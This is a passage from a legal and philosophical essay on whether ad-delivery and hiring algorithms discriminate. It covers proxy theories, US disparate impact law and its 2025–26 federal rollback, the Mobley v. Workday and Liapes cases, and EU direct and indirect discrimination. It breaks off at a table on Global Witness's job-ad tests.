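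The reasons view explains why discrimination is a distinctive wrong. Someone who turns a woman away for being a woman expresses a judgment about her, which a broken computer cannot do. The view also separates discrimination from bad luck and other disadvantages that nobody chose.

But the reasons view has trouble with cases like Jack's, and with cases where a machine replaces a person. Suppose the parcel company pays someone to hand out flyers on the street. He notices that men take them more often, so he stops offering them to women. He has nothing against women and wants only to get rid of his flyers, but he treats women differently because of their sex. An optimizer that learns the same pattern from clicks can produce the same result without anyone acting for that reason. On the reasons view, the company could stop discriminating by automating the job, even though the women would be no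 better off.

American law does not settle the matter. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Supreme Court let an employer escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without considering sex, a defense that Congress later narrowed. In *Bostock* (2020), the Court read "because of" sex as a question of causation. Hellman notes that this reading drew much criticism, and argues in *Defining Disparate Treatment* (2023) that many ambiguities remain. Zatz, in *Disparate Impact and the Unity of Equality Law* (2017), proposes shifting attention from discriminatory intent to "status causation", meaning whether a person suffers harm because of their race, sex or other status.

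Rejecting the reasons view still leaves open which proxies count. Hellman compares several answers, and they give different results for the truck flag:

- **The statistical account**, which Hellman takes from Prince and Schwarcz, gives the same answer as before: the flag is a proxy if sex drives clicks.
- **The intentional account**, from *Feeney*, asks whether someone chose the flag because it correlates with sex. Nobody did.
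- **The historical account** comes from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson. A feature is a proxy if past discrimination against a group explains why the feature picks out the people it does. If women watch fewer truck videos because employers long kept them out of such work, the flag could qualify.

The subtitle of Johnson's article, "proxies aren't intentional; they're intentional", uses the word in two senses. Nobody has to use a proxy on purpose, but a proxy is "intentional" in the philosophers' sense of being about something, here the group. Johnson does not require a present-day correlation between the feature and the group. Hellman objects that the account would miss a genetic support group on Facebook, whose members share a health risk for reasons unrelated to past injustice. Hellman also thinks Johnson relies on moral intuitions to settle a question that is meant to be descriptive.

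Hellman holds that asking whether a feature is a proxy means asking whether to treat it as the protected trait. Hellman accepts the causes view, and adds that using the feature must carry a message similar to that of using the trait itself. A hiring algorithm that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, meets both conditions, because rejecting them sends much the same message as rejecting women. ZIP codes in lending are a closer case, and their message comes from the history of redlining. By this standard the truck flag is probably not a proxy, even if all its predictive power comes from sex, since few people would see it as an insult to women. Requiring a message seriously limits the standard's use in ad delivery, where most features are obscure and the people who miss an ad never find out.

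In *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that some algorithmic discrimination is a third form, distinct from both direct and indirect discrimination.

Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that nobody discriminated in one sense of the word, not that nobody was at fault. A platform could still be negligent, or have a high degree of blame on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure. The argument also would not affect laws that cover unjustified effects without requiring intent.

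### Why a law might still require intent

One reason to require intent is that a finding of discrimination carries an accusation of wrongdoing as well as financial liability. If courts applied the word "discrimination" both to employers that had tried to reach everyone and to employers that had tried to exclude women, it would lose much of its force against those that had tried to exclude women.

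Another reason to require intent is fair notice. The parcel company knows what it is trying to do when it places an ad, but it can't know what thousands of auctions will produce. Ayres and Balkin quote a similar concern from *Counterman v. Colorado*, in which the Supreme Court required proof of a guilty state of mind before a state can punish online threats. Without that requirement, people who are unsure what the law forbids may avoid lawful speech too. An employer that feared a lawsuit over every skewed audience might stop advertising online and hire through friends of its current staff, which could easily be worse for women.

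Some fear that liability for outcomes, regardless of intent, would lead to quotas. Suppose a court held advertisers liable whenever men made up more than 55% of a job ad's audience. The surest way to comply would be to count viewers by sex and stop showing the ad to men once they reached the limit. The rule would encourage the treatment by sex it was meant to prevent. Under a similar rule for hiring, an employer might reject a better candidate to stay within the limit.

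This argument is stronger for hiring than for advertising. A man who is not shown an ad loses much less than a man who is refused a job, and everyone who applies can still compete on equal terms. A law that imposes liability for effects also need not set a fixed limit, since it can let firms justify a difference, for instance by showing that it follows from a necessary qualification.

Requiring intent could also, perversely, put more legal risk on a firm that tries to fix a skew than on one that leaves it alone, because people who correct a skew usually do so on purpose. A platform that ignores the sex of its audience acts "in spite of" the result, while one that adjusts delivery to reach more women acts, at least in part, "because of" sex. A July 2025 memorandum from the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, quoted by Hellman, illustrates the risk. It treats neutral criteria as unlawful proxies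 if someone adopts them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". The memorandum concerns recipients of federal funds, and according to Hellman the law on such cases is unsettled.

### Treating the optimizer as a risky agent

Ayres and Balkin would stop looking for intentions in software. They describe AI programs as agents that act for people and create risks but, at least in the systems of 2024, have no intentions of their own. If liability depended on intention, using such a program could protect its operator from the law. They propose two remedies:

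- **Ascribed intention.** Where a law requires an intention, courts should presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
- **Objective standards.** Courts should require the people who design, maintain and use the program to take reasonable care, whatever they had in mind.

They argue that the usual reasons for examining a person's state of mind are to protect liberty and to avoid deterring lawful conduct. A program has no liberty to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter it. They also hold that replacing a human agent with a program should not reduce the care anyone owes. That principle applies directly to the man handing out flyers.

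Their examples are defamation and copyright, but the proposal also applies to ad delivery. They compare the makers of AI systems to manufacturers, who must design carefully, test for known dangers and respond to new ones. By that standard, a platform that knew about the audits would have to measure skew in its job ads and adopt corrections whose benefits justified their cost. The parcel company would have to do what a reasonable employer does, which may only mean checking the audience breakdown and changing an ad that reached almost no women.

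The argument about liberty is the easiest to challenge, because the operator, unlike the program, can be deterred and bears the liability. Ayres and Balkin accept that people are "the real parties in interest", so the worry that employers will stop advertising applies to their proposal too. They can answer that a standard of reasonable care is less demanding than a ban on all skew.

Ascribing intention to a program by presuming that it intends foreseeable results would make nearly all skew intentional, because some skew is foreseeable in almost every campaign. The presumption would also conflict with *Feeney*, which holds that a foreseeable effect is not enough to establish a discriminatory purpose. A duty of reasonable care avoids that conflict because it doesn't attribute a purpose to anyone, but a court would still have to decide how much skew is reasonable and what baseline to measure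 it against.

Other writers would adapt the idea of intent. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person. Courts could then distinguish a fixed ranking formula from an agent that forms strategies and pursues goals over time. Civil rights advocates put less weight on intent. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) calls laws against disparate treatment inadequate for harms caused by AI, because these laws usually concern intentional discrimination.

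Any duty of care must also fall on someone. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), warns that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human responsible. Ad delivery has the opposite problem, because there are two identifiable operators and each can blame the other. The parcel company can choose its objective, bid and picture, but only Meta can see the predictions, compare thousands of job ads and change how the auction works. Under a standard of reasonable care, Meta would therefore have to do more than the company, even if neither wanted to keep women from seeing the ad.

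## Intent and effect in United States law

A woman who lives near the warehouse and never saw the parcel company's ad could try two kinds of claim in an American court. A disparate treatment claim would generally require her to prove intent, while a disparate impact claim would challenge the practice for its effects. Separate statutes cover jobs, housing and credit, and not all of them clearly allow disparate impact claims. Since April 2025, federal agencies have been trying to restrict these claims wherever they can.

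### Where the two kinds of claim come from

Until 1965, the electricity company Duke Power openly kept Black workers at a North Carolina plant in the lowest-paid department. It dropped that policy when the Civil Rights Act took effect, but it required a high school diploma, passing scores on two aptitude tests, or both for the better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Employees who had got the better jobs earlier, without a diploma or a test, continued to do them well.

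The lower courts found that the company had not adopted the requirements in order to exclude Black workers. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court did not dispute this but still ruled against the company. It held that Congress had aimed Title VII of the Act, which covers employment, at the consequences of hiring practices and not only the motives behind them. An employer therefore could not keep a requirement that shut out Black workers and had no demonstrated connection to the job.

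Five years later, the Court declined to apply the same rule under the Constitution. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., challenged a test of verbal skills that they failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that an unequal effect can be evidence of a discriminatory purpose but does not by itself violate the guarantee of equal protection. It worried that the opposite rule would cast doubt on a range of tax, welfare and licensing laws that burden some groups more than others. The Court later applied the same principle to sex in *Feeney*.

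Congress can prohibit more than the Constitution does, and whether it has depends on the statute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer credit, reviews the Supreme Court's rulings on this in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The Court has allowed claims based on effects under Title VII, the Fair Housing Act and the age discrimination law for employment. It has held that Title VI, which covers organizations that receive federal money, prohibits only intentional discrimination. It has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows claims based on effects.

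The housing decision, *Inclusive Communities* (2015), concerned a Texas agency that gave out tax credits for building low-income homes. A Dallas nonprofit argued that the agency approved too many of these homes in mostly Black areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the nonprofit could bring such a claim without proving intent. The Court reasoned that the Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and that those words refer to a result.

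The Court also set limits. A plaintiff must identify a policy and show that it caused a statistical gap; the gap alone is not enough. Courts should leave defendants room to pursue valid aims, and should avoid remedies that amount to racial quotas. *HUD Rescinds Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Nixon Peabody, describes these limits as "safeguards" against abusive cases.

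### The three-step test applied to a job ad

The details vary by statute and by court, but a disparate impact case usually has three steps:

1. **Disparity.** The plaintiff identifies a practice and shows that it harms a protected group disproportionately.
2. **Justification.** The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate need. Under Title VII, the practice must be job related and consistent with business necessity.
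3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would meet the same need with less harm.

In the earlier auction example, the parcel company's ad won 625 of 1,000 ad slots for men and 325 of 1,000 for women, so women saw it 52% as often as men. Under guidelines from 1978, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. That rule is for hiring tests and similar procedures, and a court might not apply it to an ad, since nobody has rejected the women who don't see the ad.

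The plaintiff would also have to show which practice caused the gap. If rival advertisers outbid the company to reach women, a court following *Inclusive Communities* could hardly attribute the gap to the ranking model. A paired-ad audit would help identify the cause, but few individual plaintiffs could run one, and a woman who never saw the ad may not know there was anything to challenge.

At the second step, the outcome depends on what the defendant says it needs. The example assumed that 2.0% of men and 1.2% of women click, and that 10% of the men who click and 20% of the women who click then apply. The table compares the actual delivery with an even split of the same number of impressions.

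| | As delivered | Split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Men who see the ad | 625 | 475 |
| Women who see the ad | 325 | 475 |
| Expected clicks | 16.4 | 15.2 |
| Expected applications | 2.03 | 2.09 |

Splitting delivery evenly between men and women would bring 7% fewer clicks but 3% more applications. The skewed delivery therefore does not serve the company's need if it says it needs applicants. The company could instead say it needs clicks, which the skewed delivery does increase, but a court would have to accept that clicks are what an employer legitimately wants from a job ad. The defense would be much stronger if men and women who clicked were equally likely to apply, because an even split would then reduce applications by 7%. The company might also have to bid more for the additional ad slots for women.

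At the third step, the plaintiff would propose alternatives, such as selecting completed applications as the goal or using Pope and Sydnor's method to average sex out of the predictions. The company could adopt the first, but only Meta could adopt the second. If the plaintiff sued just one of them, that defendant could answer that the better alternative was up to the other. A suit against Meta would face a further obstacle, since Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and unions, and Meta is not hiring for the warehouse.

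### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which commits the government to eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted by the housing department, HUD, 2026). The order's main objection is that this liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" whenever outcomes differ. That overstates the legal test, in which a difference in outcomes is only part of the first step and the defendant can still justify it.

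Several presidents have directed federal agencies to change their regulations and bring different cases, though a president can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court.

| Date | Agency | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | HUD | Gave priority to claims of intentional discrimination | Internal guidance |
| December 10, 2025 | Justice Department | Removed liability for effects from its Title VI regulations | Final |
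| January 14, 2026 | HUD | Proposed to remove its effects rule for housing | Still a proposal in August 2026 |
| April 22, 2026 | CFPB | Removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation | Final, effective July 21, 2026 |
| July 24, 2026 | Health department | Removed liability for effects from its Title VI regulations | Final, effective at once |
| August 10, 2026 | HUD | Proposed the same change to its own Title VI regulations | Proposal, with 60 days for comments |

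The National Apartment Association's summary for landlords, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, mentions the September memorandum. The health department acted without first inviting public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

HUD's housing rule has changed with each administration. The department adopted it in 2013 and rewrote it in 2020, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the new version before it took effect, and HUD restored the original in 2023. In January 2026 it proposed to delete the rule without replacing it. The August notice, HUD (2026), reopened the comment period on that proposal, but only for the Title VI changes.

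Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) points out that HUD leaves the courts to decide whether effects claims are valid under the Fair Housing Act. HUD relies on *Loper Bright* (2024), where the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. HUD wrote that deleting the rule "does not change any requirements or affect any rights or obligations". That is correct to the extent that *Inclusive Communities* would still bind the lower courts. But plaintiffs would lose a written standard that assigns the burden of proof at each step, and a tenant who can't afford a lawyer depends on whether HUD is willing to investigate.

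The retreat therefore affects job, housing and credit ads differently. Congress wrote the disparate impact test for jobs into Title VII in 1991, so no agency can remove it. For housing, plaintiffs can rely on a Supreme Court decision. For credit, they have only the general words of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a regulation that the Bureau has now reversed.

### What the credit rule does with proxies

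From 1977, the federal credit regulation included an "effects test" modeled on *Griggs*. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* prints the old wording beside the new. Under the old wording, which contained all three steps of the three-step test, a neutral practice could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well.

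The new commentary permits neutral practices, but a lender still breaks the law if its neutral criteria "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and were "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on those characteristics. The second quoted phrase is almost identical to wording in Attorney General Bondi's July 2025 memorandum.

The exception has two conditions. The first concerns how a criterion works, and the truck flag meets it if its predictive power comes from sex. The second concerns what a person wanted. "Designed" covers whoever built the model and "applied" covers whoever uses it, so a lender can't escape the exception merely by buying its scores from someone else. But when an optimizer finds its own proxy, no designer chose that proxy, and a lender can apply the resulting scores without knowing what they contain.

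Suppose a lender's model uses the truck flag to help decide who gets a loan.

| What happened | Does the exception for proxies apply? |
|---|---|
| An analyst added the flag because it tracks sex, to turn down more women | Yes |
| The model found the flag, and nobody at the lender knows that it tracks sex | No |
| A test showed that the flag tracks sex, and the lender kept it because it predicts repayment | Probably not |
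| The lender replaced the flag with a feature more common among women, to approve more of them | Probably |

As the second and fourth rows show, the rule could put a lender that tries to help women at more legal risk than one that never checks how its model affects them.

The third row is less certain because of an argument the Bureau makes elsewhere in the rule. Under the Act, punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was "intentional". Opponents of the rule argued that Congress must therefore have expected some violations to be unintentional. The Bureau answered that the word could distinguish degrees of intent, and that "even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behavior". If a court read the exception for proxies in the same way, a lender that ignored the test might have acted with intention. But the Bureau was writing about disregard for the law, not for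 an effect on women, and *Feeney* suggests that keeping the flag in spite of its effect is not enough to show intention.

The Bureau also changed its guidance on credit scoring systems. It deleted a warning that neutral factors in these systems could still be challenged over their effects. It kept a statement that such systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment", with a caution about cases in which staff use their own discretion alongside the score. A model that sorts applicants by a proxy still applies the same formula to all of them, so the amended guidance focuses on the loan officer rather than the model.

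The rule covers credit ads even less. The Act protects applicants, and a separate provision bars lenders from discouraging people before they apply. That provision used to cover "acts or practices", but it now covers only words and images that a lender directs at possible applicants. The Bureau adds that a message encouraging one group to apply cannot discourage people who were not meant to receive it. If a platform shows a loan ad mainly to men, the women who don't see it have received no message. The National Consumer Law Center expects more digital redlining as a result, with lenders choosing a favored audience for their best products. It notes that the Fair Housing Act still protects mortgage borrowers.

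Some lenders asked the Bureau to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race or sex to check for disparities, since other laws still make them liable for effects. The Bureau declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Lenders may well continue the practice anyway.

### The arguments for and against

The Bureau argues mainly from the text of the credit law. When the Supreme Court has allowed effects claims, it has looked for words about consequences, such as "otherwise make unavailable" in the housing law and "otherwise adversely affect" in the employment laws. The credit law has no similar words and only forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and the other listed traits.

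Opponents point to the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers mortgages and other real estate transactions. It doesn't mention consequences either, yet *Inclusive Communities* applied the effects test to it. The Bureau replies that the Court had other clues, such as an exemption in the same part of the Act for appraisers who consider factors other than race, sex and so on, which would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. The exemptions in the credit law, by contrast, allow practices such as asking about marital status, which could otherwise count as disparate treatment.

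The legislative history of the credit law supports opponents of the change. When Congress expanded the law in 1976, a Senate committee wrote that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. Supporters of the change answer that Congress had written the key words two years earlier, and that a committee report is not a law. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted effects claims under the Act with little analysis (one of those decisions was later vacated on other grounds), and two have assumed without deciding that such claims exist. The textual argument is serious, but no appeals court in the Bureau's survey has adopted it, and after *Loper Bright* judges owe the Bureau no deference.

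The Bureau's other main argument is that liability for effects pushes lenders to balance their decisions by race and sex, which is a version of the worry about quotas. Justice Scalia made this point in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), writing that Title VII's effects provisions "place a racial thumb on the scales". The Supreme Court's 2023 decision striking down race-conscious admissions at Harvard gave the Bureau more reason to think that such balancing could be unconstitutional. The Bureau also fears that lenders will avoid new policies, including AI models that could extend credit to more people.

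Opponents replied that the Bureau gave no examples of lenders balancing by race, and that approving one borrower does not mean refusing another. The argument is also stronger against some remedies than others. Setting a different cutoff for each group treats people by race, but a lender can replace a poor measure of ability to repay with a better one without doing so, even if it found the problem by comparing groups. In the job ad example, switching the goal from clicks to applications would reach more women without using anyone's sex.

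The main argument against the rule is that intent is hard to prove. In comments on the proposal, the civil rights group Lawyers' Committee (2025) described how lenders once kept credit from women. Some required applicants to have a telephone listing in their own name when couples listed their number under the husband's. Others discounted part-time income, or turned women down for having no credit history when the couple's history was in the husband's name. These practices were neutral on their face, and a woman could hardly have proved that a lender had adopted any of them to exclude her.

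Optimizers make intent harder to prove. A lender that required a telephone listing had chosen that requirement, and its managers could be asked why, but no manager chose the thousands of weights in a model. Consumer Reports (2025) argues that today's gaps in lending often come from scoring inputs and automated models rather than explicit intent. The Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund objects that the exception for proxies requires evidence that often nobody can get.

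The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, and most opposed the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) put opposition at 93% to 96% of the substantive letters. These figures measure opposition among commenters, but they have little bearing on what Congress meant in 1974. The Bureau did not claim that the rule would catch every unfair model. It wrote that if neutral policies with unequal effects escape liability, that is "a choice of Congress".

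### Challenges and state law

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the Bureau in federal court in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. It argues that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the Bureau failed to respond properly to comments or analyze the costs, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so the rule took effect in July as planned.

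State laws continue to apply whatever the federal agencies do. On September 17, 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact under its discrimination law in December 2025. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that state law may still prohibit credit decisions with a disparate impact.

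Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut employers have been unable to use AI as a defense against discrimination claims since October 1, 2026. This rule is close to what Ayres and Balkin propose, but it doesn't by itself settle whether a plaintiff must prove intent.

National lenders and platforms therefore face different rules in different states, and most will probably keep testing for effects. One industry group told the Bureau that the change would have limited practical impact for this reason. People in states with weaker laws could lose more protection.

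### One case, two outcomes: *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, and none of them hired him. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The 2024 ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* shows that claims of intent and claims of effect can fare differently on the same facts.

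Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally. She did not let Mobley amend them, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The claims about effects went ahead. A long run of rejections may be evidence of a screening tool's effects, but it is poor evidence that the company that built the tool intended to discriminate.

The judge also had to decide whether Workday was the right defendant, since it doesn't employ the people its customers hire. She rejected the argument that it was an employment agency, because it does not find jobs for workers. But she accepted that it could be liable as an agent of the employers, as MLex's *Workday must face novel bias claims over AI screening software* (2024) reported. Employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the screening and rejection of applicants, which they would traditionally do themselves. A plaintiff could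 try the same theory against Meta, but it fits less well, because Meta chooses who sees a job ad before anyone applies.

In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026, she refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). On November 10, Workday asked her to break up the age group and to refuse permission for nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, and has not yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

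Workday's arguments mostly concern the first of the three steps. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the age group. Each employer chooses whether to switch the features on. Of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had done so and nearly 500 had not. Applicants described the same results from both kinds of employer, either a rejection or silence.

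The declarations can't show whether older applicants did worse than younger ones where the features were on, because they come only from people who joined the suit, and most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. If people of every age fared equally well with and without the features, that would be good evidence that the features were not the cause.

The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data that Workday and others produced did not include it. This is another case where blindness to a trait makes discrimination harder to prove, since any effect on older people is harder to show without records of age. Plaintiffs who sue over a system's effects do not have to prove what the company intended, but they still have to measure those effects.

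Employers also use scores on their own staff. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company over layoffs, objecting to scores that workers could not accumulate while on leave. Meta denies the allegations. People often take leave because of pregnancy, illness or disability, so a score that grows only while someone is working can put them at a disadvantage even if it looks neutral. If the score influenced who lost their job, an effects claim could succeed even if nobody at Meta had thought about leave when choosing the score. A claim of intent would be stronger if managers knew about the disadvantage and wanted those workers gone.

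### Suits over a platform's own delivery

Platforms have often defended themselves with Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for content that other people supply. Because the advertiser writes the ad, a platform can argue that the advertiser is responsible for any discrimination. That defense is weaker when the complaint concerns the platform's choice of audience.

In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a 48-year-old woman said she had missed life insurance ads because of her age and sex. She challenged both the tools that let insurers exclude women and older people and Facebook's own delivery system. A California appeals court let her case proceed. It held that Section 230 did not protect Facebook at that stage because the company had allegedly built the tools and used them to decide who saw each ad, which made it more than a neutral host.

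Samantha Liapes sued under California's Unruh Act, which generally requires intentional discrimination. The court found it enough that Facebook had allegedly used sex and age themselves to sort its users, and did not ask for evidence that the company disliked women or older people. This makes *Liapes* a strong precedent against a system that takes sex as an input, but a weaker one against an optimizer that has only the truck flag. To challenge such an optimizer, a plaintiff would have to argue that the model had in effect classified people by sex, or sue under a law that covers effects.

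The District of Columbia has such a law. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta there, alleging that its delivery system steered ads for for-profit colleges toward Black users and ads for public colleges toward white users. The suit draws on the paired-ad audit of colleges by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, so the plaintiff began with the kind of measurement that Mobley's side still lacks for age. The judge let the case proceed later that year. Because the District's law covers discriminatory effects, the Equal Rights Center does not have to show what Meta's engineers intended, though Meta can still try to justify its ad delivery.

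## European law, where intent is not required

European law has two kinds of discrimination claim, and neither requires a discriminatory aim. If the parcel company's warehouse were outside Rotterdam, a woman who lived nearby and missed the ad would not have to prove that anyone wanted her to miss it. The two claims differ in how the harm comes about and in what defenses the operator can raise.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

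Directive 2006/54/EC, the main European Union (EU) law on equal treatment of men and women at work, defines both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably on grounds of sex than another person in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule or practice that would put one sex at a "particular disadvantage", unless the rule or practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

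The definition of indirect discrimination does not refer to states of mind, much as disparate impact does not in the United States. The definition of direct discrimination is less clear, because "on grounds of sex" could refer to the employer's reasons. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in *Dekker* (1990). A Dutch training center had turned down Elisabeth Dekker, its preferred candidate, because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover the cost of her leave. The center was worried about money, and all the other candidates were women too. The Court still found direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. It added that an employer's liability does not depend on fault.

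An employer accused of direct sex discrimination has few defenses, such as showing that a role requires a woman, but one accused of indirect discrimination can try to justify the practice. The parcel company's wish for applicants is plainly legitimate, but it would struggle to show that optimizing for clicks was necessary, because an even split between men and women brought slightly more applications in the earlier example.

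### When a neutral rule is direct discrimination

In 1985, Peter James and his wife, both 61, went swimming at a leisure center run by the council in Eastleigh, a town in southern England. She got in free and he paid 75 pence. The council offered free swimming to anyone who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men.

The council wanted to help people living on pensions, and the Court of Appeal accepted that its reason had nothing to do with sex. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, reversed that ruling by three votes to two. It asked whether Mr. James would have swum free but for his sex, and found that he would have. The council's motive made no difference, because the pension age itself treated men and women differently.

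The council's rule didn't mention sex, but applying it to a 61-year-old required knowing the person's sex. Every woman aged 60 to 64 swam free, and every man of that age paid. The veterans' preference in *Feeney* was less closely tied to sex, since it disadvantaged many men along with nearly all women.

The Court of Justice considered a looser match in *CHEZ* (2015). Anelia Nikolova ran a grocery shop in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria. The electricity company CHEZ had put the district's meters on pylons, six or seven meters up, where she could not read hers. In other districts it put them at about 1.7 meters. CHEZ said it put the meters in Nikolova's district higher to prevent tampering and illegal connections.

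CHEZ chose which meters to raise by district, so the practice also affected Nikolova, whom the Court treated as not being Roma herself. The Court nevertheless held that the practice would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or maintained it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. It left that decision to the Bulgarian court but listed several facts that might indicate such reasons. CHEZ had suggested that Roma people did most of the tampering, had offered no proof of this, and had kept every meter in the district raised for years, whether or not the customer had tampered with it.

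*CHEZ* therefore gives more weight to reasons than *James* does. Its phrase "introduced and/or maintained" resembles "selected or reaffirmed" in *Feeney*, and a platform that kept a feature only for its clicks could argue that its reasons were unrelated to ethnicity. But that argument would not end the case in Europe. If the Bulgarian court found no reasons related to ethnicity, the practice could still be indirect discrimination, and the company would have to show that it could not protect its meters in a less harmful way.

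### Whether a machine's proxy can be direct discrimination

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that some biased algorithms discriminate directly, although most lawyers have treated them as a problem of indirect discrimination. The category matters because an operator could try to justify an indirectly discriminatory model by its accuracy or low cost, but those justifications are generally unavailable for direct discrimination.

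They find two kinds of direct discrimination in the case law. The first is the use of an inherently discriminatory criterion, such as the pension age in *James*. A machine-learning model can learn to use such a criterion without any engineer choosing it. Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, for instance, marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". The second is a decision that a protected trait influenced, even unconsciously. Jack, the unconsciously biased employer in Hellman's example, would discriminate directly in this sense.

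A model can also copy people who discriminated directly. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications based on its past admissions. The program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background. If the selectors had rejected women for being women, it would be odd if the school could turn direct discrimination into indirect discrimination by having a computer imitate them.

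The hardest cases are proxies that match a trait closely but not exactly.

| What the decision relies on | Men who meet it | Women who meet it | Likely category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record that the person is male | 100% | 0% | Direct |
| State pension age in 1985, among people aged 60 to 64 | 0% | 100% | Direct, under *James* |
| A model's guess that the person is male, right 98% of the time | 98% | 2% | Disputed |
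| The truck flag | 80% | 20% | Indirect |

One objection is that British courts have insisted on an exact match between the criterion and the protected characteristic. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), a bakery refused to make a cake with the message "Support Gay Marriage". The UK Supreme Court found no direct discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation, partly because people of every orientation support gay marriage. By that reasoning, misclassifying 2% of women as men could be enough to make the model's classification a neutral criterion. A lawyer on the other side could answer that the model still treats people according to the sex it assigns them, and that an employer who rejects a woman because he mistakes her for a man is still acting on sex.

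Another objection is that direct discrimination is too blunt a category for proxies. A forklift license carries some information about sex, but a company that needs licensed drivers should be able to give that as its reason for requiring one. Adams-Prassl and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by claiming only that some algorithms discriminate directly, and they keep an important role for indirect discrimination. Judges must still decide how closely a proxy must match a protected characteristic, and neither *James* nor *CHEZ* sets a numerical threshold.

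The argument also requires evidence about how the model works internally. A claimant with only the audience figures can show a disadvantage, but usually can't show whether the model relied on sex, a near-perfect substitute for it, or thousands of weak clues.

### Global Witness's job ads

The campaign group Global Witness produced the audience figures behind the two main European cases on ad delivery. In 2021 it paid Facebook to run ads for real job openings in the United Kingdom. According to the law firm RPC's *NGO submits complaints on allegedly discriminatory algorithms for job ads*, the group selected link clicks as the goal and let Facebook choose the audience.

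It later ran similar tests in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa, and again in the United Kingdom. Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann told Anadolu Ajansı that the ads linked to real listings on the job site Indeed and used neutral wording and pictures (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026).

The table combines Global Witness's British figures, results across the six countries from HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* and MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, and two figures from the French case. The last column shows how many times more likely the favored sex was to see the ad, assuming equal numbers of men and women were eligible.

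| Test | Job advertised | Audience | Relative chance of seeing the ad |
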